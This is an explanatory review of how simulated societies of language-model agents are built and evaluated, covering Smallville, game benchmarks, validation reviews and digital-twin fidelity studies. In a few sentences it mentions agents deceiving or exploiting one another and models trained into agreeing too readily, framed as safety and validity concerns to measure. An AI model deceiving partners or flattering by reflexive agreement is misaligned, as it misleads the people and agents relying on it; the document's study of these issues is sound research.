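# Evaluating simulated societies of language-model agents: reviews, benchmarks and disputed measures

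## What is a simulated society of language models, and what can be measured in it?

A simulated society is a population of software agents that interact in a shared environment over many turns. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses what each agent says and does. Researchers have built simulated small towns, social networks, markets and laboratory games. Some want a substitute for human groups, because real participants are expensive to recruit and some experiments on them would be unethical. Others study how AI systems behave when many of them interact. Both groups often use nearly identical software, but they may judge the same result differently.

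### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and returns text. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot take actions by itself. An LLM agent is a language model inside a loop of ordinary code that supplies these missing parts. *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists four components: a profile, a memory, planning and a set of actions. The profile, or persona, describes the person the agent should act as, including details such as age, occupation, views and goals. Researchers write it by hand, assemble it from data about real people, or have a model generate it. Short-term memory holds the current conversation and scene. Long-term memory holds past events, often in a database that the code searches when needed. Planning breaks a goal into steps, and the action set defines what the agent can do, from free conversation to choosing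 between two words.

At each step of the simulation, the environment passes an agent a description of what it can currently perceive. The code retrieves relevant memories and combines them with this description, the agent's persona and the permitted actions into a prompt. The model returns text, the code extracts an action from it, and the environment changes accordingly. Other agents perceive the change at their next step, so one agent's output becomes another's input, and small tendencies of the underlying model can build up over a long run.

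The standard example is Smallville, a cartoon town in the style of the computer game The Sims that Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) populated with 25 agents in *Generative Agents*. The agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo because access to GPT-4 was still by invitation. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) describes later platforms with more than ten thousand agents. Although Smallville is now dated, *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of agents under survival pressure, still treats it as a central example.

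Each inhabitant of Smallville began as a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for instance, keeps a pharmacy, loves to help people, and lives with his wife Mei and his son Eddy, who studies music theory. The code split this paragraph into separate statements and stored them as John's first memories. It then added everything John perceived or did to the same list, called the "memory stream", as plain, timestamped sentences.

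The list soon outgrew what the model could read at once, so the code scored every memory and passed on only the best:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The code scaled recency, importance and relevance to run from 0 to 1 and weighted them equally. It multiplied recency by 0.995 for each game hour since it last retrieved the memory, so about 89% remained after a day, before scaling. The model rated each memory's importance from 1 to 10 when the memory was stored. It gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8. The code measured relevance, or how close the memory's meaning was to the current situation, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts.

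Two further routines, reflection and planning, worked on the memory stream. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, about two or three times per game day, the code gave the model the agent's last 100 records and prompted it for high-level questions that they could answer. It then retrieved memories for each question and had the model draw conclusions, for example that the student Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research. These "reflections" were added to the stream as new memories. The planning routine drafted each day in five to eight broad chunks, then split them into hours and finally into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Park and colleagues explain that without a plan, a model given Klaus's background and the time of day will have him eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because each answer is sensible on its own.

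One exchange in the town shows the whole loop. At 4:56 pm John is home early, and the server, which reports to each agent whatever is within its visual range, records that he sees Eddy taking a short walk. The code retrieves John's memories that Eddy is his son, has been working on a composition, and likes to walk when he thinks about music. It then prompts the model to decide whether John should react. The model outputs that he could ask about the composition, so the code rewrites John's plan from that minute on and generates his opening line. That line is a new event for Eddy and starts his own loop. Objects change in a similar way. If the café owner Isabella makes an espresso, the code queries the model about what happens to the coffee machine, and the server switches the machine's state from "off" to "brewing coffee".

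The town's most famous episode is a Valentine's Day party. Park and colleagues gave Isabella the intention to hold one and gave another agent, Maria, a crush on Klaus. The loop produced the invitations, the decorating and the date between Maria and Klaus, and five agents turned up at the café. Park and colleagues caution that verbs such as "invite" and "remember" are shorthand and do not imply human-like agency. They aimed only for believability, meaning that human raters find the behaviour plausible. The behaviour could not be checked against a real town, because Smallville is fictional.

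In the town, hand-written code ran most of the simulated world, but other designs use a language model for that too. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) presents Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind in which a "game master", as in tabletop role-playing, works out the consequences of what the agents do. The designer can restrict the game master to fixed rules or let it invent what happens. Agents can act all at once, like traders in a market, or in turn, as in a conversation. An evaluator of such a system has to assess how the world behaves as well as how the agents behave.

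### The older, rule-based kind

Social scientists simulated societies long before language models existed. In a traditional agent-based model, many agents follow hand-written rules, and group patterns arise from their behavior. *Social network analysis and agent-based modeling in social epidemiology* stresses that the investigator has to program every characteristic and rule explicitly.

The classic case is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from the late 1960s. Agents of two groups sit on a grid, and each moves if the share of its neighbours from its own group falls below a threshold. In an example from *Venues and segregation* with a threshold of 0.35, an agent with 16 like neighbours out of 24 (67%) stays, while one with 6 out of 21 (29%) moves. Repeated over the whole grid, this mild preference can produce large-scale segregation even when no agent wants it.

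Anyone can inspect that rule, change 0.35 to 0.25 and run the model again. Tang and Törnberg (2026) argue that agent-based models are scientifically valuable more for explanation than for prediction, because the researcher can trace a group pattern back to the assumptions that produced it. The drawback is that the agents are crude, and a Schelling agent cannot gossip, bargain or revise its definition of a neighbour.

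LLM agents can do all of these, because nobody has to list the possible situations in advance. But researchers no longer have a rule they can read to see why an agent acted. An LLM agent's reasons for moving house lie somewhere in the model's training, and the explanation it offers is more generated text. *Too Human to Model* (2025) argues on this ground that LLM agents are too detailed to serve as an abstraction of human behaviour and too artificial to explain it. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2026), a critical review, raises the related concern that the added realism revives old doubts about whether agent-based models are grounded enough in data. Validation means showing that a simulation is accurate enough for its intended use. The objection in *Too Human to Model* seems strong when researchers want to explain human society, but much weaker when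 they are studying the agents themselves.

### Three games

A simulated town is hard to score, so many tests instead use a game that human volunteers have already played in laboratories. The rules of these games are short, and every outcome is a number. The settings below come from Bin Tareaf (2026), *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, unless the text names another source.

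In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, for ten rounds. Each cell gives the row agent's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Papers often write these payoffs as (R, S, T, P) = (3, 0, 5, 1), where R is the reward for mutual cooperation, S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating when the other defects, T is the temptation to defect when the other cooperates, and P is the punishment for mutual defection. In a single round, an agent scores more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0). But over ten rounds, two agents that always defect get only 10 points each, compared with 30 each if they always cooperate. A mixed-motive setting is one like this, in which agents gain from cooperating but each is also tempted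 not to.

The public goods game spreads the same temptation over a group. Four agents each receive 20 points per round, for ten rounds, and decide how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool pays 0.4 points to each of the four, whoever contributed it. If agent *i* contributes *c<sub>i</sub>*, its earnings for the round are

20 − *c<sub>i</sub>* + 0.4 × (*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + *c*<sub>3</sub> + *c*<sub>4</sub>)

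An agent that contributes a point therefore loses 0.6 points overall, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. If everyone gives everything, each agent ends the round with 32 points, compared with 20 if nobody gives. If one agent free-rides while the other three give everything, it ends with 44 points and they end with 24 each. In one variant, agents can then give up points to punish others, and each point given up takes 3 from the punished agent.

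In the naming game, both players gain by agreeing. Luc Steels devised the original to test whether a language can organise itself, according to *Detection of communities with Naming Game-based methods*. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) adapts the game for language models. Its code draws two agents at random from a population of 24, and each picks a name from a pool of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. At the start, two agents that choose at random match one time in ten and each lose 35 points on average. Each agent sees a record of its last five interactions, and its prompt does not mention a wider population, so if all 24 settle on one letter, they do so through pairwise encounters. Bin Tareaf counts a convention as formed once at least 95% of the last 50 interactions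 match. Another variant adds a committed minority of agents that always give a rival name, to test how many are needed to overturn a convention.

### Two uses

Vezhnevets and colleagues name the two main kinds of users of these systems. A "Simulationist" wants a model of real social processes, and an "Evaluationist" wants a fair test of AI systems. They also add a "Dramatist", who wants a good story. They argue that one software library can serve all three, but that a single scenario cannot serve them equally well.

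Some researchers simulate societies to study people. They use LLM agents as proxies for human individuals and observe what happens to the group, which is the kind of simulation *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) covers. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) uses the term "substitution thesis" for the underlying idea that agents able to emulate humans may replace human participants in research. Ashery and colleagues state that they do not treat their agents as proxies for people. They study conventions among AI agents because such agents increasingly talk to one another. Some researchers go further and regard AI societies as a distinct object of study.

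An agent that cooperates in every round of the prisoner's dilemma shows how far apart the two uses can be. Paired with a copy of itself, it earns 60 points jointly over ten rounds, the most any pair can get, and a benchmark that scores cooperation gives it full marks. Judged as a model of people it fails badly. The human studies that Bin Tareaf uses for comparison report average cooperation rates between 0.20 and 0.50, with cooperation declining over the rounds and more defection in the last one. This agent's rate is 1.00 from beginning to end. An agent that cooperated 35% of the time would fall inside the human range and make a poor partner. (Full cooperation is not obviously ideal for AI agents either. Against a constant defector, the agent earns nothing in ten rounds and hands its opponent 50 points.)

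### What to measure, and at which level

Fidelity is how closely simulated behaviour matches that of the people it represents. Researchers usually test it against a human anchor, which is a published result from real participants, such as the range of cooperation rates above.

Consistency is whether an agent keeps the same character, beliefs and memory throughout a run. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* illustrates a failure in which two agents with opposed preferences and little openness to other views still end a conversation in agreement. The conversation looks plausible by itself, and only a short survey of each agent reveals the mismatch.

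Reasoning covers the considerations behind an agent's action, as far as its reasoning trace reveals them. The trace is the text in which the agent states those considerations before or alongside the action. Taillandier and colleagues distinguish plausible behaviour from a faithful mechanism, and warn that a simulation with only plausible behaviour may fail under conditions that differ from those observed.

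Coordination is whether agents reach a good joint outcome, such as agreeing on a name or filling a shared pool. Safety is whether agents in a group cause harm, for instance by deceiving or exploiting others. Testing a model alone may not show whether a group will be safe, and Ashery and colleagues argue that alignment, the fit between an AI system's behaviour and human values, also needs to be tested in groups.

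Fidelity matters only when agents represent people. Coordination and safety matter mostly when researchers study the AI agents themselves, although a good model of human society would also have to reproduce human failures to coordinate. Consistency and reasoning matter for both uses.

Researchers can take these measurements at the level of the single agent, the interaction between agents, or the whole population. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls these levels micro, meso and macro. In the public goods game, an agent's contribution in round one, before it has seen what the others do, is a micro measurement. How much it gives after a round in which the others gave little is a meso measurement, and whether the pool shrinks over ten rounds is a macro measurement. A good match at one level does not guarantee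 a match at another. Ye and colleagues give the example of a simulated social network that forms similar ideological clusters on every run, even though a substantial share of the agents land in different clusters each time.

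## What do the review articles say about how simulations are checked?

Several articles review the literature on LLM simulations, and each classifies the checks differently. The first, *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023), covers LLM agents in physical settings such as traffic, in social and online settings, and in hybrids such as a city during an epidemic. It lists evaluation as one of four main challenges, alongside perceiving the environment, matching human behaviour and generating actions.

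Mou and colleagues sort simulations by size and purpose. In an individual simulation, one agent imitates a particular person or type of person. In a scenario simulation, a small group of agents works on a task, such as writing software or deciding a court case. A society simulation has a larger and more varied population, and researchers study what happens to the group. These categories roughly match the two uses of simulated societies. Scenario simulations mostly test AI agents, because success means finishing the task, while society simulations mostly stand in for people.

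Other reviews are narrower. *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 122 papers, selected from 1,676 search results, on role-playing agents (RPAs), which act as a described person, alone or in groups. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2025) covers games, from those in which agents mainly make choices to those in which they mainly talk. *Generative Agents in Agent-Based Modeling* (Adornetto, 2025) compares rule-based models with LLM-driven ones and reviews the ways of validating them.

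Two reviews focus on whether simulation results are credible. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, by Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam, covers only simulations of human social behaviour. Taillandier and colleagues analysed 74 studies for the October 2026 revision of their review.

| Review | What it covers | How it sorts the checks |
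|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | LLM agents in physical, social, cyber and hybrid settings | Realism and ethics, in Chen and colleagues' summary |
| Mou and colleagues | Individuals, task groups and societies | Individuals: static or interactive tests. Task groups: task, sub-task, system. Societies: micro, macro, system |
| Chen and colleagues | Role-playing agents | Seven kinds of metric, chosen to fit the agent and the task |
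| Feng and colleagues | Agents in games | Metrics for any game, and metrics for a particular game |
| Adornetto | Rule-based and LLM-driven agent-based models | Overview of validation methods |
| Larooij and Törnberg | Simulations of human social behaviour | Five sources of evidence, subjective or objective |
| Taillandier and colleagues | LLMs as the decision-makers of simulated agents | Four levels, from the model up to the population |

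### Where the categories clash

Chen and colleagues complain that the earlier surveys' schemes overlap but don't match, so researchers pick metrics arbitrarily. Their scheme has seven kinds of metric: task performance, psychology, alignment with outside facts or human behaviour, internal consistency, social behaviour and decisions, quality of text, and bias and ethics. A researcher first lists the attributes the agents were given, such as beliefs or a work history, and chooses the metrics that other papers most often use for those attributes. The researcher then chooses metrics for the task in the same way. For a simulated society, the most common task metrics concern social behaviour, performance and psychology.

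Chen and colleagues cite Smallville as a good example. Park and colleagues interviewed its agents about their memories and plans to test their consistency. They also tracked how news spread. At the start, only one agent knew that a character named Sam was running for mayor, and by the end eight did. The density of the social network, meaning the share of pairs of agents who knew each other, rose from 0.167 to 0.74.

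Larooij and Törnberg describe the same study less favourably. They say it mainly checked whether the agents' interview answers were believable, and that its claims about friendships and the spread of news rest on a resemblance to expected patterns. The two descriptions are compatible, because Chen and colleagues ask whether a study measured the usual things, while Larooij and Törnberg ask whether the measurements show that the model is accurate. A guideline based on counts of common practice can reveal omissions, but it can't establish that the practice is sound. Chen and colleagues warn against treating their guideline as a prescriptive standard.

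Some of the disagreement between the reviews is hard to see because they use the same terms differently. Chen and colleagues use "internal consistency" to mean that an agent's behaviour fits its assigned traits. Larooij and Törnberg use it for tests of whether a whole model stays stable when its settings change, which is closer to robustness. Mou and colleagues count perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, as an "objective" test of an individual agent, so an agent could do well on an objective test without being compared with anyone's behaviour. Their "system"-level evaluation of a society covers running time, computing resources and cost.

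The reviews also define the field differently. Chen and colleagues' stated criteria exclude agents that choose from a fixed, finite set of actions. Taken literally, this rules out games like the prisoner's dilemma, which are the whole subject of Feng and colleagues' review. Larooij and Törnberg leave out work that focuses on completing tasks, which excludes most scenario simulations. Their verdict applies to simulations that stand in for human society and should not be extended to tests of AI agents.

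### How 35 simulations were validated

Larooij and Törnberg searched Scopus, a bibliographic database, on 27 March 2025 and found 209 papers. They also checked reference lists and earlier surveys, including Guo and colleagues' 2024 review of LLM multi-agent systems. They kept a paper only if a language model generated the agents' behaviour, several agents interacted, and the aim was to simulate or reproduce human social behaviour. That left 35 papers. They excluded a study of electric-vehicle charging, for instance, because its agents did not influence one another.

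The reviewers recorded each paper's main checks and any supporting ones. The counts below come from their classification, and the last column gives the sum of the two as a share of the 35 papers.

| Kind of check | Main | Supporting | Papers using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility ratings by people or LLMs | 12 | 2 | 40% |
| Resemblance to well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| Informal comparison with another model | 1 | 3 | 11% |
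| Comparison with human-generated data | 12 | 4 | 46% |
| Internal consistency, including sensitivity analysis | 1 | 3 | 11% |
| Statistical comparison with another model | 1 | 2 | 9% |

The counts of main checks add up to more than 35 because some papers have more than one. Larooij and Törnberg class the first three kinds as subjective and the last three as objective. By their count, 22 papers (63%) relied mainly on subjective checks, and 15 (43%) used only subjective checks. One person did the coding, so a second reader might have classified some borderline papers differently.

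Tests with the same label can be strong or weak. In one comparison with human data, Liu and colleagues gave shopping agents part of real customers' Amazon histories and checked whether the agents' purchases matched the rest. This test is demanding because the agents can get a particular purchase wrong. In a test for social patterns, Orlando and colleagues looked for the friendship paradox, in which most people have fewer friends than their friends have on average. Many different networks show this paradox, so finding it is weak evidence about why these agents befriended one another.

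Larooij and Törnberg judge all of this against operational validity, a standard they take from the simulation researcher Sargent. A model has operational validity if its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose and conditions of use. It doesn't have to be realistic in general. At a minimum, they want evidence that bears on the mechanism or outcome in question, comes from human data or pre-registered experimental benchmarks, and holds across multiple runs.

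Even the studies with real data rarely pass. If researchers simulate a social network to learn how its feed algorithm changes what users share, they need to show that agents share posts, respond to what they see and form ties as real users do. Showing that the simulated posts are written like real ones hardly helps. Most of the 35 papers also relied on a single run, although a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

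Larooij and Törnberg's review became somewhat less critical between preprint and publication. In the preprint, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), they found "limited awareness of historical debates" about validation. In the journal version, they say that researchers increasingly acknowledge the problem, and they count it as progress that roughly half of the studies include some external, objective check. They still conclude that neither the field's methods nor its results have solved the problem.

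### Why looking right is weak evidence

A simulation has face validity if its output looks right to a reader. Checking for this is a reasonable first step because it catches obvious errors, such as a town whose residents eat lunch three times in a row. But passing the check means little if readers cannot tell good output from bad.

Seeming human is a poor measure of how closely a language model's behaviour matches people's, because a model can seem more human than a real person. Taillandier and colleagues cite a version of the Turing test by Jones and Bergen in which judges had to tell a person from a machine. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

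Statistical comparisons often find differences that readers miss. Larooij and Törnberg report that LLM agents write longer, politer and more articulate messages than people do. Group behaviour can differ too. When Yang and colleagues simulated Reddit, their agents followed the crowd, as people do, but early likes and dislikes swayed them more strongly than they sway people. A reader who knows about herd effects would recognise the pattern and might well approve it without noticing that the effect was too large.

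Some studies use another language model as the rater. Mou and colleagues list this as a standard option beside human and automatic evaluation, and Chen and colleagues say it is fast and scales well but may not match human judgement. Larooij and Törnberg object more strongly, because a model that rates the plausibility of LLM output may share its blind spots, and research has found that such judges favour their own text. Some studies find that LLM judges agree with human raters. Larooij and Törnberg take this as a warning about untrained human raters, which seems fair because fluent text easily persuades them.

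Taillandier and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "Fluency Fallacy", in which evaluators fail to tell valid decisions from invalid ones because both come with a fluent explanation. For example, an agent might give a sensible explanation for lending a neighbour ten coins when it has none. Someone who reads only the explanation may give it a high mark, but checking a ledger would immediately show the error.

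They propose a way to measure this. Raters score the plausibility of many decisions whose validity is already known from the rules of the simulation. AUC, the "area under the curve", is then the chance that a randomly chosen valid decision scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, and the index is

FF = 1 − AUC

Raters who always score valid decisions higher get 0 on this index, and raters who are guessing get about 0.5. A value above 0.5 means that plausibility misleads them. Taillandier and colleagues have not measured the index for any simulation, so the size of the problem is unknown. In the meantime, they propose an easy remedy, which is to hide the agents' explanations and have evaluators judge only the record of votes, payments and movements.

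Resemblance to well-known social patterns has an additional weakness. Language models have read the research that describes those patterns, so a simulation may repeat a published finding that its agents' interactions did not produce. (The PIMMUR audit of published simulations pursues this problem.)

### Why language models may make an old problem worse

Rule-based models were hard to validate long before LLMs. Critics complained that modellers invented the rules, that the models were too different to compare, and that other researchers could almost never replicate the results. Some findings turned out to be caused by software bugs. Larooij and Törnberg argue that LLMs appear to fix the crudeness of rule-based agents but may make validation harder.

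Their first reason is the lack of a readable rule, a problem made worse by outputs that vary from run to run. The second is that models often portray social groups as exaggerated stereotypes, so a persona may not faithfully represent the people it describes. The third is that a model can behave erratically in situations unlike anything in its training data. This problem is most serious where simulation would be most useful, since researchers often want to know what would happen under a policy that no one has tried.

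Cost makes all of this harder to investigate. Larooij and Törnberg work through a small example with 100 agents that each interact 10 times per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to the model. At 100 tokens (word fragments) in and 100 out per call, one run cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. Testing 10 values for each of two settings, with 10 repetitions of every combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. With the larger GPT-4.1, a run cost $100. Larooij and Törnberg put the same test at half a million dollars, but 1,000 runs at $100 come to $100,000.

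Because of those costs, few researchers explore every setting of a large model. The costs don't justify running a small simulation only once, however, because ten repetitions with the cheap model would have cost $50. Runs cost correspondingly more when agents have long memories, because their prompts are much longer.

A bigger budget would do less to address the objection that LLM simulations are hard to inspect. Larooij and Törnberg say that older models were justified either by matching real data closely or, like Schelling's, by being transparent. LLM simulations currently have neither advantage. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that researchers could still use them to try out ideas early on. Better evidence on particular settings might eventually justify further uses.

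### From plausible agents to valid groups

Agents that seem reasonable individually may form a group that behaves unlike any human group. Taillandier and colleagues call this the "Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap" and trace it through four levels: the language model, the agent, the interaction between agents, and the population.

For example, training that rewards helpful, inoffensive answers can make a model too ready to agree (level one). An agent meant to stubbornly oppose a new tax then gives in too easily (level two). Its neighbours hear it agree, store that in memory and soften their positions too (level three). The town then reaches a consensus that a real town would not (level four), even though every conversation along the way might look fine.

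Errors can travel up these levels in different ways. They may simply add up, so that twice as many false memories produce twice the distortion. They may also grow, as when one false rumour tips a whole network. Or the agents may all drift towards the model's default opinion. Taillandier and colleagues propose to track this drift with a homogenisation index:

DHI(*t*) = 1 − Var(*X<sub>t</sub>*) / Var(*X*<sub>0</sub>)

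Here Var(*X<sub>t</sub>*) is the variance, or spread, of the agents' opinions at step *t*, and Var(*X*<sub>0</sub>) is the spread at the start. If the variance falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. It reaches 1 when everyone agrees and turns negative when opinions spread further apart. People sometimes converge too, so a high value does not prove an error, and the index should be compared with that of a human group.

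Larooij and Törnberg rightly ask for repeated runs, which reveal random variation but not a bias that every run shares, such as this drift. For example, the simulated town could end at 90 to 10 over the tax every time, even if a real town splits 60 to 40.

A correct total doesn't show that the simulated individuals behave realistically, because quite different individual rules can produce the same group pattern. Modellers call this equifinality. With rule-based agents, a researcher can at least write down the competing rules and test them against several patterns at once. Taillandier and colleagues point out that LLM agents provide no such rules to test. One of their proposed tests replaces the agents with random draws that make each choice equally often but never interact. If the population ends up in the same state, the agents' conversations probably don't explain the result.

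Taillandier and colleagues, like Adornetto, favour hybrid models, in which ordinary code runs part of the simulation and a language model handles selected decisions. Taillandier and colleagues imagine a drought simulation in which the code tracks soil moisture and water quotas. The language model only scores a farmer's attitude to irrigating, the pressure from neighbours and the farmer's sense of control. The code then combines these scores with a fixed formula and blocks any water withdrawal that breaks the rules.

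This prevents impossible actions, but a simulated farmer can still make a physically possible decision that is nothing like what a real farmer would do. Taillandier and colleagues use the term "physics washing" for cases in which an accurate physical model makes untested behaviour seem credible. They suggest replacing the language model with a simple rule fitted to the same human data. If the predictions for the whole river basin do not get worse, the language model has added only complexity. This seems a good test for any simulation said to need LLM agents, but no results have been reported so far.

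### What the reviews leave thin

Interaction between agents gets surprisingly little attention in this literature. Mou and colleagues evaluate a society at the level of individuals and of the whole population, with no separate level for interactions between agents. Chen and colleagues found no established metrics for an agent's social relationships, so they suggested some based on social exchange theory, which explains relationships through what people give and receive.

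Checks of agents' reasoning are similarly limited. Larooij and Törnberg group reasoning with decision-making, and the checks they describe in that category mostly compare agents' behaviour with people's behaviour or theoretical predictions. An agent that reached a human-like decision for strange reasons would pass these checks. Changes over time are also poorly tested, because the specialised benchmarks that Taillandier and colleagues list mostly test isolated tasks, while an agent may follow its persona less closely over hundreds of steps. Taillandier and colleagues propose measuring how long an agent's adherence to its persona takes to halve.

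The general schemes also offer little on safety. The last of Chen and colleagues' seven categories covers bias, stereotypes and extreme content in an agent's output. Neither that scheme nor Mou and colleagues' levels include a separate category for harm that agents do to one another, such as deceiving a trading partner. Researchers have reviewed safety benchmarks separately.

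## Do simulated people match real people one by one and as a population?

The simplest tests of fidelity have each agent answer a survey, make a choice in a game or reply to a post without interacting with other agents. Researchers then compare the results with what real people did. They can check whether each agent matches a particular person (individual fidelity) or whether the agents as a group give each answer as often as people do (population fidelity).

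Matching individuals can conflict with matching the population. Suppose 60% of people favour a policy and 40% oppose it. If every agent favours it, 60% of agents match the person they simulate, but the simulated population has no opponents. If 60% of agents, chosen at random, favour it and the rest oppose it, the simulated population has exactly the right split, but on average only 52% of agents match the person they simulate.

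### Agents built from two-hour interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 US adults to test how closely agents match individual people. Its lead author, Joon Sung Park, also led the Smallville study. The paper was earlier titled *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. The figures below come from the November 2026 revision, whose agents run on Claude Opus 5.5 instead of GPT-4o.

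Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which followed an existing sociological script and added its own follow-up questions. Participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

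To simulate a participant, the code puts the interview transcript into the model's prompt with up to four questions and instructs the model to answer as that person. Other agents get only demographic details, a paragraph the participant wrote, or the participant's other survey answers, and some get both the interview and the survey answers. No agent receives the answer it has to predict, and Park's team dropped 27 GSS questions that overlapped with the interview.

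When participants answered the GSS a second time, they repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Normalised accuracy accounts for this inconsistency by dividing an agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency. The last two columns below are calculated from the average accuracies.

| Method | GSS accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed between the most common answer and the retest |
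|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participants' own retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Normalised accuracy makes every method look good, because giving everyone the same answer already scores 75%. The last column is more informative. By that measure demographic details add almost nothing, while an interview gets the agent halfway to a person's own consistency. (The retest is not a strict ceiling. Someone who picks one of two answers at random, but favours one of them 80% of the time, repeats an answer only 68% of the time. A model that always predicts the favourite is right 80% of the time.)

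The interviews contain direct answers to about one in ten GSS questions, and clues from which the model can infer answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Two-hour interviews may be longer than necessary, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of the transcript.

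Adding interviews and surveys made agents match participants more closely on the personality questionnaire but not in the economic games, which included the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. On the questionnaire, the correlation between agents' and participants' scores rose from 0.73 with demographics alone to 0.86 with interviews and surveys. When participants retook the questionnaire, their scores correlated at 0.95 with their earlier ones. In the games, with choices scaled from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for agents given only demographics and 0.29 for agents given interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.21.

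Park and colleagues attribute this to "hyper-rationality", meaning that agents' choices are closer than people's to the option that earns the most money. They suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. The weak result matters because many simulated societies consist of games like these.

### Why another team found a weaker match

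Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) were less impressed by agents of this kind in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to 19 new pre-registered studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. They scored each twin by how close its answers were to the person's. For example, a twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 would score 0.833.

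The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for agents with only demographic details, 0.734 for agents with no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between twins and people was low, at about 0.20, but higher than the 0.145 for demographic agents.

Park's team had earlier reported a much higher correlation, partly because they calculated it differently. For each person, they correlated the agent's answers with that person's across questions. An agent can score well on this measure by agreeing with the statements that almost everyone agrees with. For each question, Peng and colleagues correlated the twins' answers with their human counterparts' across people, so twins score well only if their answers reflect who agrees more than others.

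The revised study by Park and colleagues includes a more direct test of whether agents reflect the particular people they simulate. For 200 participants, they compared each agent with the real person and with a generic agent that had no information about anyone. Agents built from demographic data agreed with the generic agent 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. For agents built from interviews and surveys, agreement was 64% with the generic agent and 73% with the person, so these agents had captured something specific to the person.

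The remaining disagreement is probably due to differences in how closely the test questions relate to the information given to the agent. Park's survey agents predict some GSS answers from others, while Peng's twins were tested on new topics. Park and colleagues say that an interview about fashion would not be worth its cost for predicting exercise habits. Three of them have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, so independent tests on new topics would be especially useful.

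### Predicting what a real user will write

Social media data lets researchers compare simulated people with what real people did outside a study. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) gave a model up to 29 of a user's past replies, with the posts they answered, and had it predict the user's next reply. They tested 650 users per language, using English and German replies from X and Luxembourgish replies from a news site. The models were small, with about 8 billion parameters, and the team tested each one as released and after fine-tuning (further training) on other users' replies.

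In one English case, a user had replied "LOL" to a post reporting NASA's announcement that July had been the hottest month on record. The original Llama model generated a joke about "the land of make believe", and the fine-tuned one generated "LOL the Moon???". Both replies were scornful like the user's, and the fine-tuned model's was also close to it in wording.

BLEU, the usual score for wording, measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised Llama's BLEU score in English from 0.053 to 0.083, and the replies also moved slightly closer in meaning to the real ones. In Luxembourgish, BLEU rose from 0.007 to 0.009 but the replies moved further from the real ones in meaning, so fine-tuning made the model sound more like a commenter without making it better at predicting what the commenter would say. Schwager and colleagues also found that a biography of the user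 added nothing once a fine-tuned model had the user's past replies.

Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) report a larger gain in a related study from the same group, *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*. They fine-tuned an even smaller model on very active X users who reply to politicians. The BLEU score for replies rose from 0.019 to 0.239 in English, but only from 0.005 to 0.021 in German. This gap between the two languages supports their advice that researchers run a simulation only in the setting where they have validated it.

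Münker and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a user would reply to a post. On a test set with equal numbers of answered and ignored posts, it was right about 97% of the time in English and 70% in German. The English figure may exaggerate how well the classifier predicts choices, because they counted every missing reply as a decision not to reply, even though some users may never have seen the post.

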